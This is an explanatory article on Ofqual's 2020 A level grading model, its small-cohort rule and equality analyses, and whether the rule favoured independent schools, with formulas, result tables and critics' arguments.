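# Ofqual's 2020 equality analysis and the claim that its grading model favoured independent schools

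## How were A level grades set in 2020, and what was the small-cohort rule?

A levels are the qualifications that students in England usually take at 18, and universities make most of their offers conditional on A level grades. The government cancelled the summer 2020 exams at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, so the exam boards issued grades from a statistical model designed by Ofqual, the exams regulator for England. The model combined each school or college's past results with its teachers' ranking of the current students. Ofqual published an equality analysis alongside the grades and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. In its figures, however, top grades rose most at independent schools, which charge fees and are outside the state system. Critics blamed a rule that relied on teachers' own grades for small classes. Four days after results day, the government and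 Ofqual stopped basing awards on the model's grades.

### Teachers' grades and rank orders

The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament on 18 March 2020 that the summer exams would not go ahead. On 31 March, in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual that students' results would be based on their teachers' judgements and other evidence, that Ofqual would standardise the approach across the country, and that the distribution of grades should follow "a similar profile to that in ...". Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that it would have due regard to this direction, and opened a consultation on how to standardise.

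The fullest account of what came next is Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report of more than 300 pages published on results day. By early June, every centre (Ofqual's word for a school or college that enters students for exams) had sent the exam boards a centre assessment grade, or CAG, for each student in each subject, along with a rank order of the students within each grade. The CAG was the grade that teachers judged the student would most likely have achieved had exams taken place.

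Ofqual wanted the ranking because teachers are better at ordering their students than at placing them on a national scale. In the research it reviewed, roughly a third of teachers' estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. Estimated and actual grades were still fairly strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.85.

The CAGs were high in 2020 too. They would have put 37.7% of A level entries at grade A or above, up from 25.2% in 2019, whereas that share had changed by only about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019. They would also have raised the share at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how a student would do on a good day. That is reasonable for any one student, but every year some students have a bad day, and national results based on these predictions would leave out all of those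 bad days.

Besides limiting inflation, standardising was meant to make grades consistent between centres. Schools had closed, and Ofqual could not train teachers to a common standard before they made their judgements. Some centres would be generous and others strict, so two equally able students could get different grades because of where they studied.

### The standardisation model

Ofqual's answer was the Direct Centre Performance model. For each subject at each centre, it predicted what share of the students would reach each grade or higher, starting from the grades that the centre's students had achieved in the past. For most A levels the past meant 2017, 2018 and 2019. The model then adjusted this history for prior attainment, which at A level meant students' average GCSE score (GCSEs are the exams that students take at 16):

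predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the centre's past students who reached the grade. The term p is the share expected to reach it, based on those students' GCSE scores and how students with similar scores did nationally, and q is the same expectation for the 2020 students. The difference q − p therefore measures how much stronger or weaker the 2020 group is than its predecessors. The factor r, between 0 and 1, shrinks the adjustment when the boards could not match many students to a GCSE record.

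Ofqual worked through an example of an invented centre with 35 students. In the past, 42.7% of the centre's students had achieved a B or better. National patterns implied 38.3% for the past students and 43.7% for the new ones, and r was 0.89, so the prediction rose to 47.5%. The exam boards then filled that distribution from the teachers' rank order, which gave the top 17 students at least a B at this stage. To bring the whole subject into line with a national prediction, the boards then converted each student's position into a notional mark and set one national cut-off per grade. The resulting grade was the student's calculated grade.

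On the eve of results, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) described every grade as based on teachers' judgements, either alone or combined with statistics. This was accurate, but in large classes the model used only teachers' rankings of their students, and the CAGs had no effect on the distribution of grades.

The method also needs enough students. In a class of four, each student is 25% of the distribution, and a few unusually strong or weak students in earlier years can change the prediction a lot. Ofqual concluded that no statistical model could reliably predict grades for particularly small groups, so it used CAGs for them.

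### The small-cohort rule

The rule that did this appears in the interim report and, in the form that bound the exam boards, in Ofqual's *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020*. It starts from a measure of size, which covers both the number of students entering the subject at the centre in 2020 (n) and the total number who entered it there over the past years in the data (N). The measure is the harmonic mean of the two:

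H = 2 ÷ (1/n + 1/N)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. With 3 current students and 97 past students, the ordinary average is 50 but the harmonic mean is 5.8, and it would stay below 6 however many past students were added. Ofqual chose it because past results are a poor guide to the current class when either group is small.

The size measure then determined how much weight the CAGs received:

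- Below 5, the CAGs stood. This included centres with no past entries in the subject, which the rule treated as having a size of zero.
- From 5 to 15, the boards blended the two sources. The weight on the CAGs was (15 − H) ÷ 10 and the model took the remainder, so the teachers' influence fell in a straight line from full weight at 5 to none at 15.
- Above 15, the model's distribution applied alone.

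The boards applied blending to a class's grade distribution rather than to individual grades. They calculated a blended share for each grade, converted it into a number of students, rounded to the nearest whole number and assigned grades in rank order. A student in a blended class could therefore still receive a grade below their CAG.

Suppose that teachers put 50% of a class at A or above and the model predicts 30%. The outcome depends on the size of the class:

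| Students in 2020 | Past entries | Size measure (H) | Weight on CAGs | Share at A or above | Students at A or above: teachers' figure → result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0.9 | 48% | 2 → 2 |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 0.3 | 36% | 4 → 3 |
| 30 | 90 | 45 | 0 | 30% | 15 → 9 |

For the class of eight, the sum is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36%. The teachers were equally optimistic in all three classes, relative to the model. The smallest class kept both of its top grades while the largest lost six of its 15. (The example simplifies one step. In the binding version the model's share came from grades that the boards had already given to whole students, so a class of eight would have entered the formula at 25% or 37.5% and not at 30%. Either figure still yields three students.)

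Press accounts that gave the rule as "fewer than 15 students" left out the past entries. Ofqual used the same number in its summary, but added "when looking across the current entry and the historical data". If a centre enters the same number of students every year and has three years of history, its size measure is one and a half times its yearly entry. A steady class of three or fewer was therefore graded on CAGs alone, a class of four to nine on a blend of CAGs and the model, and a class of ten or more on the model alone, even if it had fewer than 15 students. The rule did apply to a class of 40 at a centre with only five past entries, because its size measure was about 8.9, and its CAGs carried 61% of the weight.

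Ofqual had considered a smoother formula that followed the statistical error in the predictions more directly, with a weight on the CAGs of 6 ÷ (H + 6). Under this formula the CAGs would always have had some influence, and would still have carried about 12% of the weight at a size of 45. Ofqual wanted grades in large classes to depend on the statistics alone, but cutting the curve off at a chosen size would have treated nearly identical classes on either side of the cut differently. The straight-line taper avoided that jump. It gave the CAGs about the same weight as the smoother formula at a size of 12 (0.30 against 0.33) but far more at a size of 6 (0.9 against 0.5). Ofqual gave the CAGs this extra weight in very small classes because it wanted to avoid "anomalous and potentially indefensible adjustments" where only a few students were involved.

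The thresholds of 5 and 15 were a compromise. Higher thresholds would have protected more students from unreliable predictions, but they would have let more over-optimistic teacher grades stand and reduced the number of students graded by a common method. Ofqual tested three pairs on 2019 data, assuming that teachers would place 30% of students one grade too high. The share of A level entries graded A or above exceeded the prediction by 0.43 percentage points with thresholds of 1 and 10, 0.89 points with 5 and 15, and 1.51 points with 10 and 20. Ofqual chose the middle pair and accepted the rise in grades that would follow.

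### Why the rule mattered more at A level

The same thresholds applied to GCSEs. In the 2019 data, 18.5% of A level students were in classes with a size measure of 15 or less, compared with 0.8% for the first group of reformed GCSEs (English language, English literature and mathematics). Nearly everyone takes those three GCSEs at 16, whereas most A level students take only three subjects from a list of 57, so many A level classes are small.

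The 18.5% leaves out a further 2.0% of A level students whose centres had no past entries in the subject and who would also have received their CAGs. Adding them, the rule would have covered about a fifth of A level entries. Only around 5% would have been on CAGs alone, with some 15% on a blend and the rest on the model. (These are counts of entries, so a student with three A levels appears three times and could fall under the rule in one subject and outside it in another.)

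The reach of the small-cohort rule also varied widely between subjects. In 2020, cohorts were small enough for the CAGs to stand at 69.7% of centres entering students for German and 72.4% of those entering students for Latin. The model alone set the distribution at 2.1% of centres in German. In mathematics, CAGs stood at 9.1% of centres and the model alone set the distribution at 70.9%. The share of students whose CAGs stood was lower than the share of centres, because centres with small cohorts each entered few students.

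### Results day and the reversal

Before results day, Ofqual warned in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that grades would be slightly higher than in 2019, because it had put fairness to students ahead of exact statistical alignment where it thought this appropriate. Students received their calculated grades on 13 August. The share of entries at A or above was 27.6%, 2.4 percentage points more than in 2019 and about 10 points less than the CAGs would have produced. The calculated grade matched the CAG for 58.7% of entries. It was lower for about 39%, nearly always by one grade, and higher for about 2%.

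The reversal came on 17 August. In the Department for Education's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, the government attributed the change to "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" and anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated, and Williamson said that an appeals process could not reasonably resolve them. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, apologised the same day for the anguish and uncertainty the approach had caused. Each student would now receive the higher of their CAG and calculated grade. According to Ofqual's *Changes to awarding GCSE AS A level EPQ AEA summer 2020*, this rule also applied to A level results already issued, and GCSE students received their grades on the same basis on 20 August.

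No student's final grade could be lower than their CAG, so at least 37.7% of the A level entries in Ofqual's data ended up at A or above. The reversal also removed most of the small-cohort rule's effect, because teachers' grades now counted for students in large classes too. Ofqual had done its equality analysis before the reversal, using the calculated grades of 13 August, and the same report's figures for independent schools are also for those grades.

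## What did Ofqual's equality analyses test and find?

Ofqual looked for bias in the 2020 process four times. It reviewed earlier research in April, tried the model on 2019 data before results day, analysed the calculated grades for results day, and published a longer report towards the end of the year. It covered socio-economic status (SES) and protected characteristics, which are the traits, such as sex, race and disability, on which the Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination.

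An attainment gap is the difference between two groups' results. Ofqual did not want standardisation to widen or narrow existing gaps beyond their natural variation, so it checked the 2020 grades for changes in these gaps. A large gap raised no concern if it had been just as large before 2020.

### The literature review

CAGs came from teachers, so Ofqual first needed to know whether teachers judge some groups more generously than others. *Equality impact assessment* (Lee and Walter, 2020) reviewed comparisons of teacher assessment with test scores, as well as studies of the A level grades that teachers predict for university applicants and of the estimates that exam boards previously collected from teachers.

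The comparisons with test scores showed small effects that varied by subject. In a study of about 6,000 primary school pupils, teachers rated those with special educational needs below their test scores in English and science. Among about two million students in England, ethnic minority students did worse on teacher assessment than on tests in English, better in maths, and about the same in science.

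Grades predicted for university applications showed a clearer pattern by social class. Among applicants in 2009, 50% of the grades predicted for the lowest class were too high, compared with 36% for the highest. The apparent effect of class may reflect the link between class and attainment, according to a similar study of applicants in 2010. UCAS, the university admissions service, found that severe over-predictions were up to 10 percentage points more common for the most disadvantaged applicants than for the least, but less than 3 points more common once it allowed for other factors. Among high attainers, disadvantaged applicants were instead about one percentage point more likely to have their grades under-predicted.

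Lee and Walter concluded that ethnicity and disadvantage probably affected how accurately teachers predicted grades, usually leading them to over-predict, but that nobody had properly estimated by how much. They found no research that directly examined how teachers rank students, a serious gap because rankings were the only teacher judgement the model used for large classes. They expected bias in grading to carry over into ranking, but had no evidence on how strongly. In a 2021 follow-up review, Ofqual described teacher assessment as more vulnerable to bias than tests because it is more subjective.

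### The test on 2019 data

Before choosing the final model, Ofqual used two versions of it to predict 2019 results from earlier years, and compared the predictions with the grades that students had actually achieved. For each centre it calculated the error in the predicted share of students at a given grade or above (A and C at A level, 7 and 4 at GCSE). It then tested whether these errors varied with the centre's mix of students, using a regression of the form:

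prediction error = α + β × student mix + γ × (entry size, prior attainment) + e

The student mix covered the shares of students who were female, were white, had special educational needs, spoke English as an additional language, were eligible for free school meals (which go to children from low-income families) or lived in deprived areas. A β near zero means the model was about as accurate for centres with many such students as for centres with few.

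Ofqual ran the test in five GCSE subjects and in A level biology, French and religious studies. Most effects were tiny. In GCSE English language, each extra percentage point of female students was associated with an under-prediction of 0.08 points at grade 4 or above. Only the roughly 8% of centres with at least 12.5 points more girls than average would therefore have lost more than one point. Outside A level French, the strongest effect was in GCSE history, where 10 points more white students on free school meals was associated with an over-prediction of 1.6 points at grade 4. Some effects in A level French were slightly larger, but Ofqual considered the sample too small to be reliable.

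A second part of the test examined centres whose student mix had changed between 2018 and 2019. In English language, a 20-point rise in the share of girls was associated with a 2.4-point rise in actual results at grade 4, but only a 1.2-point rise in the model's predictions. Ofqual found this reassuring because changes in student mix would affect results less than in a normal year. It also means that the model captured only half of a real change in results. Few centres change that much in a year, so the effect on national figures would have been small.

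Ofqual did not apply its small-cohort rule during testing, and the equality test reused the predictions from that testing. There were also no CAGs for 2019 that could have replaced them. The omission matters most for French. In 2020 the model alone set the grade distribution at 9.1% of centres entering students for French, while 51.2% of centres used CAGs alone and the boards blended the two at the rest. The model alone set the distribution at 33.3% of centres in religious studies and 66.0% in biology.

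Ofqual nevertheless wrote that the approach had been "proven not to differentially advantage or disadvantage" any demographic or socio-economic group. This claim is too strong because the test covered eight subjects and excluded both the small-cohort rule and the teachers' rankings. Later in the same report, Ofqual acknowledged that the test could not measure bias in the whole process because it left out the rankings.

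### The analysis of the calculated grades

The analysis published on results day did cover the whole process, because it used the calculated grades. Ofqual took 471,229 A level entries by 18-year-olds in 30 subjects at 2,547 centres and compared them with entries in the same subjects at the same centres in 2018 and 2019. It measured socioeconomic status by the deprivation of the area where a student lived, and divided students into low, middle and high groups of roughly equal size.

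These were the gaps in the share of entries at grade A or above, in percentage points:

| Gap | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High SES over low SES | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Not eligible for free school meals over eligible | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| No special educational needs over special educational needs | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Female over male | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| White over Black | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
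| First language English over other | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |

Ofqual argued that gaps seldom stay constant, even with exams, and that the changes between 2019 and 2020 were similar in size to those between 2018 and 2019. This holds for SES and gender but is less convincing for special educational needs, where the gap grew by 1.9 points after shrinking by 1.0 the year before. The comparison also covers only two earlier years, so each gap has just one earlier change by which to judge normal variation.

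Ofqual's figures partly explain the free school meals gap. The average GCSE score of eligible students, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 61.65 in the 2019 group to 61.13 in the 2020 group, while that of other students hardly changed. Eligible students would therefore probably have had somewhat weaker A level results even with exams.

Ofqual also tested a concern from the research literature that high-attaining students from poorer areas would lose out. Among students with high GCSE scores, the share of entries at A or above rose by 3.8 percentage points for the low SES group (from 44.8% to 48.6%) and by 3.7 points for the high SES group (from 52.1% to 55.8%). Any penalty specific to high-attaining students from poorer areas was too small to show in these averages.

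### The regression and its threshold

Ofqual also fitted a regression to three years of data, because simple gaps between groups can be misleading when the groups differ in several ways at once. Limited computing power restricted the analysis to the ten most popular subjects, which had over a million entries. Ofqual converted each grade to a number, from 0 for a fail (U) to 6 for A*, and related it to the student's GCSE attainment, gender, ethnicity, language, special educational needs, free school meals eligibility and SES, and to the subject and year. The model also allowed for some centres and some students generally doing better than others. Its key terms combined a characteristic with the year 2020 to measure how much a gap had changed since 2019 among otherwise similar students.

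With so many entries, even a trivial change can be statistically significant. Ofqual therefore judged each change by its standardised effect size, which is the change divided by the overall spread of grades in the model. It set the threshold for a notable effect at 0.1, half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect, and described this as highly cautious. The threshold is about 0.12 of a grade, equivalent to one entry in every eight or nine in a group moving by a whole grade relative to the comparison group.

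Gender was the only characteristic that reached the threshold. Male students had outperformed comparable female students by 0.16 of a grade in 2018 and 0.11 in 2019, but in 2020 this lead disappeared (−0.01). Ofqual argued that the change had begun in 2019 and so did not appear to come from the 2020 process. But the lead fell more than twice as much in 2020 as in 2019, so an existing trend may account for only part of the 2020 drop.

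The gaps linked to poverty moved in opposite directions between 2019 and 2020. High SES students were 0.10 of a grade ahead of comparable low SES students in 2019 and 0.04 ahead in 2020. Students on free school meals were 0.04 of a grade behind comparable students in 2019 and 0.08 behind in 2020, but they had also been 0.08 behind in 2018.

Among the changes below the threshold, the most concerning was for students with special educational needs but no statement, the formal document that sets out a child's support. They were 0.03 of a grade behind comparable students in 2018, 0.02 ahead in 2019 and 0.07 behind in 2020. The change from 2019 to 2020 was five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Black students were 0.09 of a grade behind comparable white students in both 2018 and 2019, and 0.14 behind in 2020. Both changes are small, and the grading process did not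 necessarily cause them. "No notable effect" here means that changes were below a chosen size, so it is consistent with some groups losing a little ground.

Ofqual ran separate regressions for mathematics and French. The main analysis had excluded mathematics because its exams had changed too recently. Between 2019 and 2020, male students' lead in mathematics fell from 0.51 of a grade to 0.34, close to its 2018 level, and the gap between students from the most and least deprived areas narrowed from 0.09 to 0.05. In French, students with English as an additional language extended their lead over otherwise similar students from 0.17 of a grade to 0.34. However, the two years' French figures may not be comparable, because the characteristics in the model explained 6% of the variation in grades in 2019 and 44% in 2020.

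### The later report on all three sets of grades

After the reversal, students no longer held the grades used in this analysis. In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020) repeated it for the CAGs, the calculated grades and the final grades (the higher of the two for each student). They also added GCSEs, which had about 4.2 million entries in 2020.

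The analyses found no evidence of systematic bias against students with protected characteristics or from disadvantaged backgrounds in either the calculated or the final grades. The gaps between groups were closest to those of earlier years in the calculated grades, and slightly further from them in the CAGs and final grades. The clearest effect of switching to final grades was an overall rise in results.

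The male lead at A level disappeared in all three sets of grades, while there was no equivalent change at GCSE. Lee and colleagues took this as some assurance that the A level change was real and not a bias in favour of girls. The GCSE comparison supports them, since the same process was used there. The agreement between the three sets is weaker evidence, because all three drew on teachers' judgements.

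Lee and colleagues found one exception to the general finding. There was some evidence that GCSE students with low prior attainment and no recorded SES, most of them at independent schools, received disproportionately overestimated grades. These students accounted for some 6,300 entries, about 0.15% of the GCSE total. The effect was equally noticeable in the CAGs, the calculated grades and the final grades, so standardisation had not removed the teachers' overestimates. This may have been because classes were small enough for CAGs to stand, or because schools' strong past results kept the grades up. Lee and colleagues did not see the effect at A level.

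Ofqual has repeated such analyses every year since, starting with Ofqual's *Summer 2021 student-level equalities analysis* (2021) and most recently in December 2025.

### Did standardisation cost poorer students more?

All of these analyses compared 2020 with earlier years. On results day, many people instead compared the grades teachers had submitted with the grades students received. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) gave the figures by SES, and Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) and Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that poorer students had lost more. Standardisation cut the share of entries at C or above by 10.4 percentage points for low SES students and by 8.3 for high SES students.

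Ofqual replied that firm conclusions were difficult because centres had varied in their generosity, research showed that teachers over-estimate disadvantaged students more, and high SES students already had higher results, which left less room for over-generous CAGs. The annex also gives results for 2018 and 2019, which can be used to test this reply. The table's figures are percentages of entries, except for the last two columns, which are in percentage points.

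| Grade and SES group | 2019 result | 2020 CAGs | 2020 calculated | Removed by standardisation | Calculated grades compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or above, low | 72.6 | 85.0 | 74.6 | 10.4 | +2.0 |
| C or above, middle | 77.2 | 87.7 | 78.2 | 9.5 | +1.0 |
| C or above, high | 80.3 | 89.3 | 81.0 | 8.3 | +0.7 |
| A or above, low | 20.0 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 10.4 | +1.0 |
| A or above, middle | 24.0 | 35.8 | 24.6 | 11.2 | +0.6 |
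| A or above, high | 27.6 | 39.7 | 28.3 | 11.4 | +0.7 |

At C or above, the CAGs were 12.4 percentage points higher than the 2019 results for low SES students and 9.0 points higher for high SES students. By this measure, teachers had been more generous to low SES students. Standardisation removed most of the rise for everyone but left low SES students with the largest improvement on 2019. At A or above, it removed more from high SES students.

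The figures fit Ofqual's point about room for generosity better than its point about teachers favouring disadvantaged students. In 2019, 27.4% of low SES entries and 19.7% of high SES entries fell below a C. The CAGs would have cut the first share by about 45% and the second by about 46%. Teachers were therefore about equally generous to both groups near this grade, but the low SES group had more entries below it.

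The critics' figure was still correct, and students experienced the lowered grades as a loss. Of the low SES entries with a CAG of C or above, a net 12% fell below C after standardisation, compared with 9% of the high SES entries. At A or above, high SES students lost more percentage points, but low SES students lost a larger share of their top grades, a net 33% compared with 29%. Standardisation widened the SES gap at C or above from 4.3 percentage points in the CAGs to 6.4 in the calculated grades, but the gap was still narrower than the 7.7 points under exams in 2019.

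So the disagreement is about which baseline is right. Standardisation took away real progress by poorer students at grade C if the CAGs were accurate, but mostly removed optimistic grading if the 2020 students would have performed much like those of 2019. The size of the overall rise in CAGs favours the second view for the groups as a whole, but group averages cannot show whether any particular student deserved the grade they lost.

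*Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) later examined which students had been downgraded most, using data on 246,110 A level students. For 10.3% of them, the calculated grades were at least three grades lower than the CAGs in total, for example one grade lower in each of three subjects. After accounting for students' centres and subjects, the researchers found no evidence that SES, special educational needs or home language affected the chance of such a drop. Girls and Asian students had slightly higher chances. At a typical centre, the modelled probability was 15.7% for a white girl, 14.5% for a white boy and 17% for an Asian girl.

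Ofqual announced this research in a news story, *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), and concluded that students from poorer families "were treated fairly". The research supports a narrower claim, that poorer students were no more likely to suffer a large drop than others taking similar subjects at the same centre. Because the result compares students within centres, it would not show whether poorer students were concentrated at schools and colleges with larger downgrades.

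## Did the small-cohort rule favour independent schools?

On results day, Ofqual broke down the calculated grades by type of school or college, for centres with entries in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The first three columns show the percentage of entries at grade A or above. The last two show the change since 2019 in percentage points.

| Type of centre | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change at A or above | Change at C or above |
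|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3 | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Academy | 24.9 | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Selective state school | 37.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 21.6 | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Other | 23.6 | 24.4 | 28.0 | +3.6 | +5.0 |

(Academies are state schools that local authorities do not run. "Other" includes special schools, tutorial colleges and new state schools known as free schools.)

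Top grades rose more than twice as much at independent schools as at comprehensives. The share of entries graded C or above rose slightly less at independent schools, but they had less room to improve. In 2019, 12.4% of their entries were graded below a C, compared with 27.9% at comprehensives. In 2020 that share fell by about 19% at independent schools and 9% at comprehensives, so the results at C or above are not good evidence against the critics.

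### The critics' argument

FFT Education Datalab (2020), an education research group, argued on results day that teachers' grades were generous and that the small-cohort rule let them count in small classes. Independent schools had more small classes than other centres, so they kept more of these generous grades.

Results by subject strongly support the part of this argument about small classes. In Latin, music and German, where roughly 70% of centres kept their CAGs, the share of students at A or above exceeded the national prediction by 19.7, 17.5 and 15.8 percentage points. The excess was 10.1 points in French, where about half of centres kept them, and only 0.4 in mathematics, where fewer than a tenth did. The match is imperfect because these are shares of centres, not students. In accounting, 31.9% of centres kept their CAGs, but results were only 0.9 points above prediction.

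Students who took both mathematics and further mathematics provide a useful check, because comparing their two grades removes most differences in ability. Further mathematics classes are usually smaller. In 2019, 73.3% of these students got a higher grade in mathematics than in further mathematics, but in 2020 only 57.4% did. The share with a higher grade in further mathematics rose from 0.2% to 3.1%. Ofqual attributed the change to small cohorts.

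The evidence on class sizes is more mixed, because it shows that independent schools differed greatly from colleges but much less from local authority schools. Channel 4 FactCheck (2020) reported FFT's estimates that independent schools entered an average of 9.4 students per A level subject, compared with 11 at local authority schools and 33 at colleges. Using 2019 data, FFT estimated that about a tenth of independent schools' entries were in subjects with five or fewer students at the school, a higher share than at any other type of centre. About two-fifths were in subjects with 15 or fewer, but this was also true of local authority schools.

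### How much could the rule explain?

A partial breakdown of the rule's coverage appeared in December, in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). It counted the entries in classes where the CAGs stood, but not those in blended classes, and there appears to be no published count of blended classes by type of school. The table below shows the entries on CAGs alone as a percentage of each type's total, alongside the rise in the share at A or above since 2019. (The rise at independent schools is 5.4 points here, not 4.7, because these figures include centres without entries in 2018.)

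| Type of centre | Entries on CAGs alone (%) | Rise in calculated grades (points) | Rise in final grades (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 23.1 | 8.2 | 19.9 |
| Free school | 17.3 | 2.8 | 13.6 |
| Independent | 8.3 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Secondary modern | 7.6 | 3.1 | 11.5 |
| Further education college | 5.9 | 1.5 | 11.6 |
| Comprehensive | 5.4 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Academy | 4.4 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| Selective state school | 1.9 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
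| Tertiary college | 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Sixth-form college | 0.6 | 0.2 | 9.7 |

At independent schools, 8.3% of entries were graded on CAGs alone, compared with 4.1% elsewhere, although three-quarters of all entries graded this way were at other types of centre. The calculated grades generally rose more where more entries were graded on CAGs alone. Free schools were the main exception. The share of their entries graded this way was twice that of independent schools, but their grades rose only about half as much.

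The classes on CAGs alone explain little of the independent schools' lead over comprehensives. In these classes, 59.7% of independent entries received an A or above. Leaving them out lowers the independent schools' overall figure from 48.7% to 47.7%, which is still 4.4 points above 2019. The same calculation for comprehensives leaves a rise of 1.9 points. The lead therefore only shrinks from 2.7 points to 2.5. (This compares the larger classes of 2020 with classes of all sizes in 2019, because the report does not split the 2019 results by class size.)

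Most of the rule's effect on the lead would therefore have to come from blended classes. FFT's estimates allow a rough calculation:

- About 30% of independent entries were in classes of six to 15. If CAGs carried half the weight there and were 17 points above the 2019 results, blending added about 2.6 points to the share at A or above. The classes on CAGs alone added about 1.4, making 4.0 in total.
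- Comprehensives probably had at least as large a share of entries in classes of six to 15, and their CAGs were about 13 points above the 2019 results. Blending would have added about 2.0 points and the classes on CAGs alone about 0.9, making 2.9 in total.

On these assumptions, the rule accounts for most of the rise at independent schools but only about one point of their 2.7-point lead over comprehensives. The totals are probably too high, because most classes of 10 to 15 were graded by the model alone. But the rule's share of the lead could be too low if independent schools' blended classes were smaller than those of comprehensives, or if independent schools' teachers were especially generous in grading those classes. The rule explains the gap with sixth-form colleges much better, because those colleges had few small classes.

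Lenon, dean of education at the University of Buckingham, answered "yes and no" when asked whether independent schools had done well. In *A-level Results 2020*, Lenon (2020) agreed that small classes had helped them, and noted that they support subjects such as Latin, Greek and music that are less common in state schools. But most independent sixth forms are fairly large, and the same model applied to their bigger classes as to those at other schools. Schools that had been improving got no credit for it. One private school student told Tes that half of the school's A* students had been downgraded. Standardisation lowered 33.8% of CAGs at independent schools, the smallest share of any type of centre, compared with 41.2% at comprehensives.

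### Other explanations

On results day, a Sutton Trust researcher told Tes (*A levels*, 2020) that the independent schools' rise might reflect either their small classes or their already higher rate of top grades. The Education Policy Institute's *A level results day 2020* (2020) also listed past achievement as a possible cause, along with class size and differences in how centres estimated grades.

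Independent schools started with a larger share of top grades, so a uniform percentage increase would give them a larger gain in percentage points. A reader of FFT's post pointed out that the share of entries at A or above grew by about 11% at independent schools and 10% at comprehensives. FFT replied that percentage points were the more meaningful measure. The choice of measure makes a large difference, since the share of entries below an A fell by 8.4% at independent schools and only 2.5% at comprehensives.

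Selective state schools are a better test. They began with 36.0% of entries at A or above, much closer to independent schools than to comprehensives, but their share grew by only about 3%. A high starting point was therefore not enough to produce a large rise. Selective schools also had few entries graded on CAGs alone, which is consistent with the critics' argument. The starting point may still explain part of the rise at independent schools, because they have more students close to the A boundary and the same generosity moves more of them across it.

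The low results of 2019 explain a little more of the independent schools' larger gain in 2020. The share of grades at A or above fell in 2019 by 1.9 points at independent schools and 1.5 at comprehensives. The model also drew on earlier years, so it would have reversed part of this fall. Between 2018 and 2020, the share rose 2.8 points at independent schools and 0.5 at comprehensives, a difference of 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 when measured from 2019.

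The independent schools' students may also have been stronger than the previous year's. Ofqual told Channel 4 that changes in prior attainment could have affected results, but it referred to Key Stage 2, the tests children take at 11, whereas the A level model used GCSE results. Ofqual's results by centre type do not include GCSE scores, so they cannot show whether the students were stronger.

A change in who took A levels, or in which subjects, could have had a similar effect. Independent schools had 3,865 fewer entries in 2020 than in 2019, a fall of 3.8%. But even if all the missing entries would have been graded below an A, their absence would have raised the share at A or above by only 1.7 percentage points.

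GCSE results give the strongest reason to think that the rule mattered, because few GCSE classes were small enough for it to apply. Teachers at independent schools were still generous, and the share of entries there with a final grade of 7 or above (roughly the old grade A) was 10.7 percentage points higher than in 2019. The calculated GCSE grades, which students never received, would have raised this share by only 1.2 points. About a ninth of the rise at GCSE was therefore already present in the calculated grades, compared with about a third at independent schools at A level. The two qualifications differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if the rule let generous grades stand in small classes.

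### Why Ofqual accepted higher grades in small classes

Ofqual's main defence was that predictions for very small groups are unreliable, which Channel 4 accepted. The rule also applied to every type of centre. Ofqual told Channel 4 that fully standardising very small entries would not have been feasible for special schools, pupil referral units (which teach children outside mainstream schools) or tutorial centres.

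Ofqual expected the rule to raise national results. It considered marking down larger classes until the national figures matched the prediction, but this would have given students in those classes worse grades than the model predicted, to offset the more generous grades in small classes. Ofqual rejected this as an absolute disadvantage to those students and let the national results rise.

That protected the grades of students in large classes, but not their chances of getting a university place. Lenon noted that more applicants than usual had met their offers, so the most selective universities filled quickly and had less room for students who narrowly missed theirs. A student in a large class could therefore miss out on a place even if their grade was exactly what the model predicted.

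In some subjects, the rise was also much larger than Ofqual had expected. Its simulation on 2019 data put the excess at A or above at 5.0 percentage points in German and 4.4 in Latin. The actual figure was roughly three times as high in German and four times as high in Latin. Even the strictest thresholds that Ofqual thought defensible left a simulated excess of 2.9 points in German.

### Did Ofqual consider the effect on independent schools?

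Tes' *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020) reported the day after results that Ofqual had not considered the advantage to independent schools. Tes based this on the interim report, which does not analyse how the rule would affect them. Tes asked Ofqual for comment but printed no reply on this point, only a statement from the day before that there was "simply no evidence" of bias. Geoff Barton, who led the Association of School and College Leaders, told Tes that "nobody saw this coming".

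Channel 4 asked Ofqual whether it had considered that the rule might favour independent schools. Ofqual answered that its arrangements were the fairest possible and that CAGs were the most reliable evidence for small cohorts, which did not settle the question. It also said that its model "does not distinguish between different types of centres" and so could not be biased for or against any of them. Channel 4 concluded that the available data were not definitive, but that Ofqual could have foreseen the effect, since it already knew that teachers tended to be optimistic and that independent schools had smaller classes.

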